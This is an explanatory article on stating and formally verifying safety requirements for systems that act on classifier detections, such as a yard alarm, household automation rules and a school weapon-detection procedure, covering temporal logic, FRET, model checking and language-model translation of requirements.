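# Checking Safety Requirements for Systems That Act on What Their Sensors Detect

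## The systems, and what a safety requirement on them says

Many automatic systems take readings from a sensor, run a trained program that classifies what the readings show, and then act on the result, for example by sounding a siren, calling the police or braking a car. A safety requirement on such a system is a statement of something it must never do, such as sound the siren when it has detected no intruder. Engineers can check a requirement by testing the system on examples. They can also write the requirement in logic and prove that the system meets it, which is called formal verification. Proofs about programs go back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials was correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), a textbook on applying formal verification to neural networks, opens with this history.

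Such systems are already in use. Arlo sells home cameras whose software detects break-ins and fires (Morgan, 2026, *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*). *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) is about an airborne wildfire detector that issues an alert when a network's score for a pair of infrared images passes a threshold. Some schools run weapon detectors on their cameras. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, an alert over a snack bag led to armed police handcuffing a student.

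### From a reading to a siren

In an invented example, a camera and a heat sensor cover a fenced yard behind a workshop. All the numbers are invented too. Once a minute, software reduces the camera's pictures to one number for motion, m, from 0 (nothing moved) to 1 (nearly the whole picture changed). The heat sensor supplies one number for warmth, w, also between 0 and 1. A classifier turns the two numbers into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, τ (the Greek letter tau), set here to 0.6, the reading counts as a detection. A decision rule then turns detections into actions. In this system, the rule is one line of code that sounds the siren if a detection arrives while the owner has the system armed.

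In other systems, the decision rule may be a procedure that people follow. Under the Edmonton Police Service's *Enhanced Call Verification* policy, officers go out to an intrusion alarm only if certain conditions hold. One condition is an exterior breach, such as breaking glass, together with motion indoors.

Requirements on the yard system use three statements. P, "intruder present", is true when an intruder is in the yard. D, "intruder detected", is true when the classifier's score exceeds τ. A, "action", is true when the system acts, here by sounding the siren. P and D can differ, because the classifier can miss an intruder or detect one that isn't there. Driverless cars have the same problem. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that a car's control module uses well-established technology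 but relies on the output of a perception system, and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct."

### What the classifier computes

The yard's classifier is a neural network, which for present purposes means a stack of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit in the stack multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds up the products and a constant. A function with the name ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) then leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero. The yard's network has two such units, and its score is the first minus the second:

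h₁ = ReLU(m + w − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(m − w)

score = h₁ − h₂

The first unit's value grows with motion and warmth together. The second unit's value rises above zero only when there is more motion than warmth, as with a branch in the wind, and it lowers the score. In a real system, a training program sets the weights instead of a person, adjusting them repeatedly until the scores on labelled recordings are mostly right. The resulting weights are numbers like 0.9137, and there is no simple explanation of what each unit represents. Real networks are also far bigger, but they are built the same way. One experiment in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used a network with 262,144 units in a single layer.

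Four readings from the yard show how the score behaves.

| What is in the yard | m | w | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Result with τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person walking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Detection, correct |
| A branch in the wind | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | No detection, correct |
| A large dog | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | False alarm |
| A person crouching in a thick coat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Miss |

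A false alarm is a detection or action when no intruder is present. A miss is a failure to detect or act when an intruder is there. The owner could stop the dog from setting off the siren by raising τ to 0.8, and the walking person would still set it off. But someone creeping along the fence, with motion 0.5 and warmth 0.7, scores 0.7, the same as the dog, so no value of τ separates the two. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and only a better classifier or another sensor can reduce both.

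### Why acting on nothing needs its own requirement

A requirement for high overall accuracy, with both errors combined in one figure, can still allow frequent false alarms because the yard is nearly always empty. At one reading a minute, the classifier produces 525,600 scores a year. If intruders spend ten minutes a year in the yard, silence is the right output for all but ten of those readings. A classifier that errs on one empty-yard reading in 10,000 is 99.99% accurate on them, but if the system is always armed, it sounds the siren with nobody there about 53 times a year, or once a week.

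Police records of burglar alarms in use look much like this. Pittsburgh's police reviewed the nearly 9,100 burglar alarm calls they received in 2023, and 39 of them had led to a police report, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*. Six calls, about one in 1,500, involved a real alarm, meaning a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. Sampson (2002), in *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police, put the false share of alarm calls at between 94 and 98 percent, and the Edmonton Police Service put it at 96 percent for 2016. These figures probably overstate the false share a little, since police may have recorded a false alarm when a burglar fled without leaving a trace, but it would take a great many such cases to change the figures much. The figures also cover only alarms that went off, so they don't measure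 how often a break-in set off no alarm.

The harm comes from the action. A score of 0.7 for a dog harms nobody if it only goes into a log file, but a siren wakes the street, and a call to the police takes officers away from other work. Pittsburgh's police department counted nearly 4,200 staff hours spent on such calls in one year. This is a reason to put a requirement on the action itself, separate from any requirement to catch intruders.

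In 2023, the US Department of Transportation proposed a rule on automatic emergency braking. The proposal listed performance tests with stopped and slower cars ahead and, under a separate heading, a "False Activation Requirement" with two scenarios. One involves a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over damaged pavement so that traffic can cross. The current rule, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), still defines the plate.

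### "Something bad never happens"

For the yard, the requirement on action is that the siren does not sound without a detection. Stating this in logic requires a few ordinary words with fixed meanings. "Not D" is true exactly when D is false. "D and A" is true when both D and A are true. "D implies A" is false only when D is true and A is false. It is therefore true whenever D is false, which strikes most people as odd at first, and it does not mean that D causes A. "For all" applies a statement to every member of a collection, so one exception makes it false.

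In these terms, the requirement is that, for all readings, not D implies not A. Equivalently, the combination "not D and A", a siren without a detection, must never occur.

Computer scientists call a claim of that form a safety property. The term goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which defines a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. The precise definition most people use comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. If the siren sounds at 2:14 in the morning with no detection, the run has broken the requirement at 2:14, whatever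 the system does afterward. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any point in a run. "The siren will sound eventually" is an example, because however long the siren has been silent, it might yet sound.

A deadline changes that. "The siren sounds within ten seconds of a detection" is definitely violated once ten seconds have passed without the siren sounding, so it is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, even though it requires an action.

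"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. If the wire to a yard's siren is cut, the owner would not call the yard safe, yet the system satisfies "no siren without a detection". The newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is true of requirements that only forbid actions, but not of those with deadlines, since the dead siren breaks the ten-second requirement at the first detection. A requirement that only forbids actions must therefore always be paired with one that requires the system to act.

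### Testing and verification

The obvious way to find out whether the yard meets such a requirement is to test it. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Quanta Magazine that people usually run tests "until they've exhausted their resources and patience." A test shows what happens only on the input the tester tried. Verification, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin define it, is a mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region.

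The difference shows up even in the yard's tiny network. Suppose the owner wants no detection when almost nothing moves, and states the region as motion between 0 and 0.2 with any warmth from 0 to 1. An engineer tries four readings:

- motion 0, warmth 0: score 0
- motion 0.1, warmth 0.3: score 0
- motion 0.2, warmth 0.5: score 0.2
- motion 0, warmth 1: score 0.5

All four stay below 0.6, but if the engineer stopped there, they would miss that motion 0.2 with warmth 1 scores 0.7. A sun-warmed wall with a shadow moving across it could produce this input. An input that is inside the region and violates the property is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that searches for counterexamples, and it proves the property if it can show that none exist.

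If we shrink the region so that warmth is at most 0.8, then motion plus warmth minus 0.5 is at most 0.5. The second unit can only lower the score, so the score never exceeds 0.5 anywhere in the smaller region. This short argument covers infinitely many readings. With two inputs, testing readings on a fine grid could come close to covering them all, but this is impossible with images. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each only black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits.

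Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, say the great advantage of verification is that it covers unseen data and corner cases, whereas statistical evaluation covers only a finite sample. But the proof about the yard concerns pairs of numbers and a score, so it provides information about D and none about P. A recording from a night when the owner knows the yard was empty does provide information about P, so testing remains useful however good the proofs become.

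Some requirements also can't be stated precisely enough for a verifier to prove. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but no such definition exists for recognizing a cat in a picture or a person in a yard. Albarghouthi concludes that proving a network fully correct at such a task is unrealistic. A verifier can still prove particular properties of the network. One of the earliest examples, from work by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, concerns a network that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft, called intruders. The network gives a score to each possible command, including "do nothing", and the aircraft follows the command with the lowest score. The property requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast.

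This is close to the yard's requirement that the system take no action when nothing is near. But proving this property would not quite guarantee that the aircraft does nothing, because another command could score even lower. Albarghouthi and a number of others in the field think that stating the right property is harder than verifying it.

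## Turning the requirement into a logical property

"Take no action when no intruder is detected" can mean two things. Read literally, it is about the classifier's score. But an owner who says it may well mean that the siren should stay silent when nobody is in the yard. The literal reading is R1 and the other is R2:

- R1: not D implies not A. If the classifier detects no intruder, the system takes no action.
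- R2: not P implies not A. If no intruder is in the yard, the system takes no action.

Each formula is false in exactly one of four cases. For R1, they are:

| D | A | R1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The siren sounds for the walking person |
| true | false | true | The classifier detects the dog while the system is disarmed |
| false | true | false | A bug sounds the siren at a score of 0.1 |
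| false | false | true | A branch moves and the siren stays silent |

For R2, P takes the place of D:

| P | A | R2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The siren sounds for the walking person |
| true | false | true | The siren stays silent for the crouching person |
| false | true | false | The dog sets off the siren |
| false | false | true | A branch moves and the siren stays silent |

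When the dog sets off the siren, the system breaks R2 but not R1, since there was a detection. If a software bug sounds the siren while someone crouches by the fence undetected, the system breaks R1 but satisfies R2, because there was an intruder.

### Requirements on the world and specifications of the machine

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, drew this distinction for software in general. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, but the software receives no signal when a visitor enters. Jackson and Zave call a statement of what the customer wants from the world a requirement, and Zave writes on her website that requirements are only about the environment. A specification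 describes behavior of the machine that would bring about what the customer wants.

A specification must be something a programmer can implement directly, so it can mention only what the machine can sense or do, can constrain only what the machine controls, and can't depend on the future. R2 fails the first condition because no wire carries P into the controller. R1 passes, since the controller computes D from two readings it receives and A is its own output.

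Jackson and Zave get from the specification back to the requirement by adding facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. Visitors to the zoo can't enter without pushing the barrier, and they can't push it while it is locked. So if the software never lets pushes outnumber coins, entries will never outnumber coins.

The yard needs a similar link, "not P implies not D", meaning that an empty yard produces no detection. With it, R2 follows from R1:

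1. Suppose no intruder is present (not P).
2. By the link, there is no detection (not D).
3. By R1, there is no action (not A).

The decision rule has to supply R1, which an engineer can check by analyzing the code. The sensors and the classifier have to supply the link, under the conditions of this particular yard. The link can be split into two claims. The first, "In an empty yard, motion stays at or below 0.2 and warmth at or below 0.8", is about the yard and its sensors, and only observation can support it. The second, "Every such reading scores at most 0.6", is about the network, and the short proof given earlier covers it. The dog makes the first claim false because its motion is 0.6. If the engineer widens the region to include the dog's reading, the second claim becomes false because the dog scores 0.7. With images, even writing down the region is a problem. Xie and colleagues point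 out that for stop signs, it would mean capturing every possible position, shape and orientation in pixels.

R1 is worth proving even if the link sometimes fails. If R1 always holds, every siren in an empty yard comes with a false detection, so false alarms can't be more frequent than false detections.

Proofs about single components can miss what happens when the parts run together. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) describes an aircraft collision avoidance network that should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Other researchers had found such networks unsafe in a closed loop, where each piece of advice changes the next situation, although the networks had passed verification in isolation. The yard could also have a loop if the siren had a flashing lamp. Suppose that on a warm evening the lamp's light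 raises motion to 0.6 while warmth is also 0.6. That reading scores 0.7, so the siren would keep triggering itself all night without breaking R1.

### The siren that never sounds

The siren with the cut wire satisfies R2 as well as R1. Similarly, a turnstile that stays locked satisfies the requirement that nobody enters without paying. The zoo therefore has a second requirement, that anyone who has paid may enter. The equivalent for the yard is R3, which requires that if an intruder is present, action follows within a stated time, such as two minutes.

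Jackson and Zave found that nobody could implement their second requirement as it stood, because a visitor who has paid might still be stuck in the queue or behind a police cordon. They narrowed it to require only that the machine not prevent the visitor from entering. R3 also needs narrowing, because the yard's sensors report once a minute. Someone who climbs in just after one reading and leaves 40 seconds later does not appear in any reading. An achievable R3 would cover only intruders who stay for at least a minute.

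Different cases can also produce the same sensor readings, a harder problem that rewording R3 alone can't solve. The creeping person produced motion 0.5 and warmth 0.7. Suppose a dog produces the same two numbers on another night. R2 requires silence for the dog and R3 requires the siren for the person, but the controller receives identical inputs, so no program using these sensors can satisfy both requirements every time. An engineer can hope to prove R1 outright, but will usually have to settle for measuring how often R2 and R3 fail.

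This is also why "act if and only if an intruder is present" is usually too strong. It amounts to R2 plus R3 with a time limit of zero, so the siren would have to start the instant an intruder arrived and stop the instant he left. Replacing P with D makes the formula possible to implement, but the siren would then stop at the first reading below the threshold, with no hold time, and the owner could no longer disarm the system.

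### What the engineer has to settle

Suppose the yard's siren has a manual button and a test mode, and also serves as the workshop's fire alarm. R1 as written forbids all three uses. A corrected version is "A implies (D or button or test or fire)". Such exceptions are common in real rules. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found at least one "unless" clause in 22.6% of the sections of Virginia's driving law they studied, and at least one "except" clause in 30.2%. Each exception weakens the property. If a fault leaves the test mode switched on, the siren can sound at any time without violating the corrected R1, so the test mode probably needs its own requirement, such as ending after five minutes.

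The engineer also has to decide what counts as an action. Jackson and Zave start with designations, which are careful informal descriptions of how to recognize each event in the world. A could be the controller's command to the siren, the sound itself, a call to the police or a message to the owner's phone. If A is the sound, a short circuit in the siren's wiring can violate R1, and no analysis of the code would find that fault. If A includes messages to the owner, R1 forbids the system from telling the owner that the camera has failed. It seems sensible here to define A as the controller switching on the siren or calling the police.

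Missing readings are easy to overlook. Suppose the heat sensor's cable comes loose and the software fills in zero for warmth. The walking person, with motion 0.8, now scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The system detects no one and the siren stays off, yet R1 still holds. An intruder could therefore defeat the alarm by cutting one cable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component explicitly report "unknown" or "degraded" when readings are missing or too uncertain. D then has three possible values, and the engineer must decide what the system does when D is "unknown".

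The right response depends on the system. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) presents formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One of them makes the robot stop moving at once if it loses track of the person. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot, but a burglar alarm has no harmless option, since it may miss a burglar if it stays silent and wake the neighbours because of a loose cable if it sounds the siren. Sending the owner a message is a reasonable compromise, as long as messages don't count as actions.

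Time limits need numbers, and some of these come from physics. In the turnstile, at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push. The software therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. Waiting for part of that time is useful because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. The 250-millisecond limit for unlocking after payment keeps visitors from waiting unreasonably long. Other numbers are matters of judgment. Chakraborty and colleagues turned "timely" into 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, relying on an expert's experience of dressing experiments. They turned "a high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions into a probability of at least 0.9, which would allow the robot to miss one in ten. Stating the number lets readers dispute whether that is acceptable.

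### Adding time to the formulas

The formulas so far describe a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators for sequences of moments, here one step per minute. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain the standard set, which includes "always" (written G) and "eventually" (written F), and versions with time limits. There are also operators that look backward. The yard needs three:

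- Always: always (not D implies not A). This is R1, applied at every step.
- Within k steps: always (P implies A within 2 steps). This is R3 with its two-minute limit.
- At some point in the last k steps: always (A implies D at some point in the last 2 steps). The siren may sound only if there is a detection now or there was one up to two minutes ago.

The backward-looking formula is looser than R1, as a short run of the system shows.

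| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

R1 fails at minute 3, when the siren is on without a detection. The backward-looking formula holds throughout, because minutes 3 and 4 are both within two steps of the detection. It would fail if the siren were still on at minute 5. The backward-looking formula is also convenient for a programmer, because the controller can evaluate it from stored detections without knowing the future.

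A formula over steps can miss what happens between them. If the intruder comes and goes between two readings, P is false at every step, so this version of R3 holds even though he was in the yard. Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar warning about "immediately", which in their formulas means "at the same step" and doesn't establish that a physical robot reacts with no delay.

Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues also cover, has basic statements that compare numbers with thresholds, much as D compares the score with τ. It can also measure by how much a statement holds or fails. The dog's score is over the threshold by 0.1 and the crouching person's is under it by 0.5, so a small change to τ might remove the false alarm but would not fix the miss.

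### Writing requirements in structured English

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in a restricted form of English, called FRETISH, and generates the formulas. A sentence has fixed fields. The component that must comply, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The engineer can add a scope (such as an operating mode), a triggering condition, a probability and a timing word such as "always", "immediately" or "within". One example on slides from NASA is "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". R1 fits the same pattern:

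*The controller shall always satisfy if !detected then !siren*

The exclamation mark means "not". The sentence has no scope, so it applies at all times and corresponds to "always (not D implies not A)".

The requirement "Upon !detected the controller shall immediately satisfy !siren" looks very similar but means something else. According to a NASA tutorial, a condition triggers the response when it becomes true. The robot's loss-of-tracking requirement has the same form, and the formula FRET generates for it covers the start of a run and each moment when the condition changes from false to true. In the yard, the siren would have to be silent at the moment a detection ends, but it could start ten minutes later, with still nothing detected, without violating the requirement.

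Chakraborty and colleagues put 146 plain-English requirements through FRET. They split those that contained several obligations and merged duplicates, which left 117 distinct requirements. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert about what ambiguous requirements meant.

FRET can also check whether any program could satisfy a set of requirements together, a property called realizability. Here the check found a contradiction between one requirement that had the robot confirm a command at once in ambiguous or risky situations and others that had it use several channels of communication before confirming. In four of the six categories of requirements, the check also found failures at the first moment of a run, because nobody had stated what was true when the robot started. The yard has this problem too, since D has no value until the first reading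 arrives.

Suppose an engineer runs such a check on the yard, with P and D as inputs. R1 and R3 conflict, because the inputs could include an intruder whom the classifier never detects. R1 then requires silence and R3 requires the siren. Adding the assumption that a detection follows within one step of an intruder's presence removes the conflict and shows that R3 depends on the classifier not missing people. Without R3, R1 and R2 pass the check because a siren that never sounds satisfies both, so the check can't reveal that R3 is missing.

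### Translation by language models

Language models can draft formulas from ordinary English, though with mixed accuracy. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five tries at each. On a single try, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Only 17% of attempts were correct on the hardest requirement, a short one that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Many attempts reversed the implication to, in effect, "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed", which does not forbid the override when one of the conditions holds.

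Longer industrial requirements are harder for a model working alone. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic statements but translated only 43.8% of the requirements correctly, so most of its errors came from combining the statements. For instance, it read "unless" as "not" where the requirement meant "until". When the researchers had the model first build a tree of the requirement's parts, then used fixed rules to produce the final formula, accuracy rose to 88.4%. FRETISH can serve as this kind of intermediate step. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that translating through FRETISH gave clearly better results than direct translation in one project.

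A formula that a program accepts may still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested requirements that depend on context and found that 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

Some of the errors come from ambiguity in the English. "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" doesn't specify whether a robot may pass through B before it reaches A. NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' system, has several models write formulas, computes sequences of events that satisfy some formulas but not others, and feeds these back for revision. It scored 87.8% and 75.8% on two sets of test sentences. After the researchers removed sentences that were ambiguous in this way and reworded a few others, it scored 96.4% and 100%. Ordinary prompting of the same models scored 93.4% and 97.4% on the cleaned sets, so most of the gain came from cleaning the test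 sets.

Virginia's driving law was a harder test, with sections averaging 273 words. There were no correct formulas to compare with, so the researchers took a shortest sequence of events that broke each generated formula and asked people whether it also broke the law. For 89 of 106 sections (83.9%), most raters said it did. A formula can pass this check and still be wrong about other sequences, so 83.9% probably overestimates the share that were fully correct. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies and would probably do better.

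The same check works on a single requirement and needs no training in logic. For example, a model might translate "the siren may sound for a detection, except while the owner has muted it" as "always ((D and not muted) implies A)". A detection with no siren while the system is unmuted breaks this formula. The owner can see that the sentence allows this case, so the formula is wrong. The sentence forbids a siren while the system is muted, which "always (A implies (D and not muted))" captures.

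## Checking the rule that turns a detection into an action

R1 involves only detections and actions, so an engineer can check it on the decision rule alone and ignore the sensors and the network. The engineer treats D as an input that can be yes or no at each reading. If R1 holds for every possible sequence of yes and no, it holds with any classifier, however inaccurate. But a counterexample may need a sequence that the real classifier never produces, and the engineer then has to judge whether the counterexample matters.

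The yard's one-line rule passes immediately, because it sounds the siren only if a detection arrives while the system is armed. But suppose the owner is tired of stray detections and wants the siren to start only after two in a row. The owner also wants it to keep sounding for k more readings, with k set to 3, so that an intruder can't silence it by ducking behind a shed. The new rule has to remember whether the previous reading was a detection, and it needs a counter for the remaining hold time. At each reading, it takes the first of these steps that applies:

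1. If this reading and the previous one are both detections, turn the siren on and set the counter to 3.
2. If the counter is above 0, keep the siren on and lower the counter by 1.
3. In all other cases, leave the siren off.

### Trying every state

Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019), in *SAFECHAIN*, describe model checking as an automatic, exhaustive check of whether a model of a system complies with stated properties. The model must have a finite number of states, where a state is everything the system remembers from one moment to the next. The yard's rule remembers a yes or no and a number from 0 to 3, which makes eight combinations. A model checker starts from the state at power-up (no previous detection, counter at 0) and tries both values of D. It records any new state that results and repeats the process until nothing new turns up. Here it reaches six of the eight combinations:

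| Previous reading a detection? | Counter | Siren if D is yes | Siren if D is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | off | off |
| yes | 0 | on | off |
| yes | 3 | on | on |
| no | 2 | on | on |
| no | 1 | on | on |
| yes | 1 | on | on |

These 12 cases cover every run of the rule, however long. Testing a single ten-hour night as thoroughly would mean trying all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of 600 readings. The model checker needs far less work because the siren does the same thing next after any two nights that leave the rule in the same state.

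R1 fails in the last four rows, where the siren is on although D is no. A model checker reports such a failure as a run that leads to it, and the shortest one here has three readings:

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | yes | yes | no |
| Counter afterward | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A | no | yes | yes |

At reading 2, the siren is on without a detection. The owner asked for this, so the rule is correct and the property is wrong. The repaired property is the backward-looking formula from the previous section with a limit of 3: always (A implies D at some point in the last 3 steps). To check it, the model must also record how long ago the last detection was, which raises the number of reachable states to nine and cases to 18. The property holds in all 18 cases.

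Changing a property until it passes is risky, since an engineer can weaken it until it no longer excludes anything of interest. A siren that starts after a single detection would also satisfy the repaired formula. The owner wants two detections in a row, so a separate property must state that the siren switches on only when D is yes at both the current reading and the one before. Another property, "always (two detections in a row imply A)", requires the siren to sound. The rule satisfies both of these properties.

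Waiting for a second detection delays the siren by a minute. If an intruder climbs in just after a reading, the first detection comes almost a minute later and the second a minute after that. The siren therefore just meets R3's two-minute limit, provided the classifier detects him both times.

A model checker is most useful for finding mistakes in cases that testers don't think to try. Suppose the programmer implements disarming by skipping all three steps, so that the counter keeps its value while the system is off. The owner disarms the system during an alarm, with the counter at 3, and arms it again the next evening. The siren then sounds at the first reading, with nothing detected. A tester who tries only break-ins on an armed system would miss this. A model checker would find a run of six readings that breaks the repaired property: two detections, one reading while disarmed, and three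 armed readings with no detection. The siren is still on at the sixth reading, four steps after the last detection. The programmer can fix the bug by clearing the rule's memory whenever the owner disarms the system.

The model checker finds this bug only if the model includes the disarm switch. The proof covers only the model, so someone still has to make sure that the model includes everything that can turn the siren on.

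### An alarm with three sensors

*Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks* (Lanotte, Merro and Tini, 2018) models an alarm much like the yard's. Each of three rooms has a sensor, and a small program for each sensor reports "on" or "off" to a manager program. The manager sounds the alarm if any of the three programs reports "on", and the alarm continues for k time steps after the last detection.

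In the three-room model, too, plain R1 fails during the hold time, and the repaired property holds if D means that at least one sensor reports someone. The main difference is that a single detection starts the alarm or restarts the countdown from k, while the yard's rule needs two in a row for either. One faulty sensor that reports someone every few steps could keep the three-room alarm sounding indefinitely, and the repaired property would still hold.

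Lanotte and colleagues also give each sensor one probability of reporting someone in an empty room and another of missing someone who is there. Checking R1 doesn't require these probabilities, but R2 depends on the sensors as well as the rule. If each sensor wrongly reports someone in one reading in 1,000 (an invented rate), at least one of the three does so in about three readings in 1,000, and each error sounds the alarm for at least k + 1 steps.

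The paper's main subject is attacks on the sensors. In one example, an attacker feeds a sensor's program a false "presence" signal for a chosen period. The manager follows its rule, so the alarm sounds in an empty building. The repaired property still holds under this attack, but R2 does not. Lanotte and colleagues measure the damage as the probability that the attacked system behaves differently from the normal one within a given number of time steps. This probability can't be calculated from the decision rule alone, because it also depends on how often the sensors err without an attack.

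### Hundreds of household rules

A home may have dozens of decision rules that affect each other. Services such as IFTTT let people write rules of the form "if trigger, then action" for their lights, locks and cameras. Hsu and colleagues found two rules on IFTTT that are each reasonable but can together frighten people in their own home. One starts a security camera when the owner's device disconnects from the home Wi-Fi. The other turns on lights and speakers to scare an intruder when the camera detects motion. An attacker who jams the Wi-Fi while the owner is at home starts the camera, which can then set off the lights and speakers with no intruder present.

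Hsu and colleagues' system, SafeChain, uses model checking to look for such combinations. A state consists of the current values of every device's settings and readings, and the rules determine how one state leads to the next. The user or an expert supplies properties, such as "the front door is never unlocked while the camera is off". Any device listed as vulnerable can take any value at any time, as D could in the yard.

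Their example for the front door has five rules. When the owner's car comes near, the outside light and the camera turn on. When the camera is on, the door unlocks. When the car leaves, the door locks, the locked door turns off the light, and the light turns off the camera. The owner wanted a recording of everyone who enters. Now suppose an attacker can falsify the car's position and the light's status:

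1. The attacker reports that the car is home. The camera turns on and the door unlocks.
2. The attacker reports that the light is off. The camera turns off.
3. The door is unlocked and nothing is recording.

The attacker never touched the lock or the camera. Someone reading the five rules one at a time would probably not notice the problem.

Larger homes are harder to check because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of devices. Hsu and colleagues encoded 4,161 real IFTTT rules, which together have roughly 2⁶⁵⁰ states. SafeChain reduces the number of states in two ways before the model checker starts. It groups values that trigger the same actions, so that 11 possible temperatures become four ranges. It also drops every device that can't affect the property, even indirectly, such as the television when the property is about the front door.

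SafeChain checked random samples of up to 300 of these rules in less than a second. Without the two reductions, NuSMV, an off-the-shelf model checker, took more than 15 minutes on some samples. SafeChain also uses NuSMV for the final check, so the whole speedup comes from shrinking the model. Each property in the test concerned a single randomly chosen attribute, which favored SafeChain because most devices could be dropped from the model. But the time rose only slightly with 500 rules and more attributes in the property.

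These results give little evidence about whether the model matches the home, because Hsu and colleagues assumed in their accuracy tests that the list of vulnerable devices was right and that the model of the surroundings was accurate. In everyday use, SafeChain predicts a range for each sensor's readings over a short period, for example by using a weather forecast for tomorrow's temperatures. It repeats the check when the period ends or a reading falls outside the range.

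### A rule that people carry out

At Kenwood High School, the decision rule was a procedure for staff. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, searches the school's camera footage for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that when a possible weapon meets a set threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review it before passing it to the schools.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the next step. Trained staff in the school system's Department of School Safety look at each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department notifies the county police. If they cancel it, "no further law enforcement or safety action is taken." For any one alert, this can be written as a temporal property:

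*always (cancelled implies always not A)*

A stands for anyone acting on the alert, for example by reporting it to the police. The second "always" makes the ban permanent from the moment of cancellation, so acting on the alert even once after that permanently violates the property.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. The school system's timeline can be run through the property one event at a time:

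| Time | Event | Cancelled? | A | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review | no | no | holds |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police review and cancel it | yes | no | holds |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | yes | yes | broken |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | yes | yes | already broken |

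The call at 7:17 broke the rule, at least 11 minutes after the cancellation. If A meant only the arrival of police, the violation would occur at 7:23. The call is the better choice for A because a violation at 7:17 leaves six minutes to turn the officers back.

The people named in the procedure followed it. The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes and didn't call the police. A model that includes only the software, the reviewers and the police would therefore satisfy the property. But the school system also sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators and staff "for awareness purposes", and the principal was one of them. According to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department.

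The model could give each recipient three possible states: hasn't seen the alert, has seen only the alert, or has seen the cancellation too. Fifteen people would then have 3¹⁵ combinations of states, about 14 million, which is a modest number for a model checker. In the short counterexample, a recipient opens the alert, the reviewers cancel it, and the recipient misses the cancellation and calls the police. This is easy to see in hindsight, but when the schools introduced the system in 2023, someone would have had to think of modeling people whose official role was only to be aware.

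### What the inspector general found

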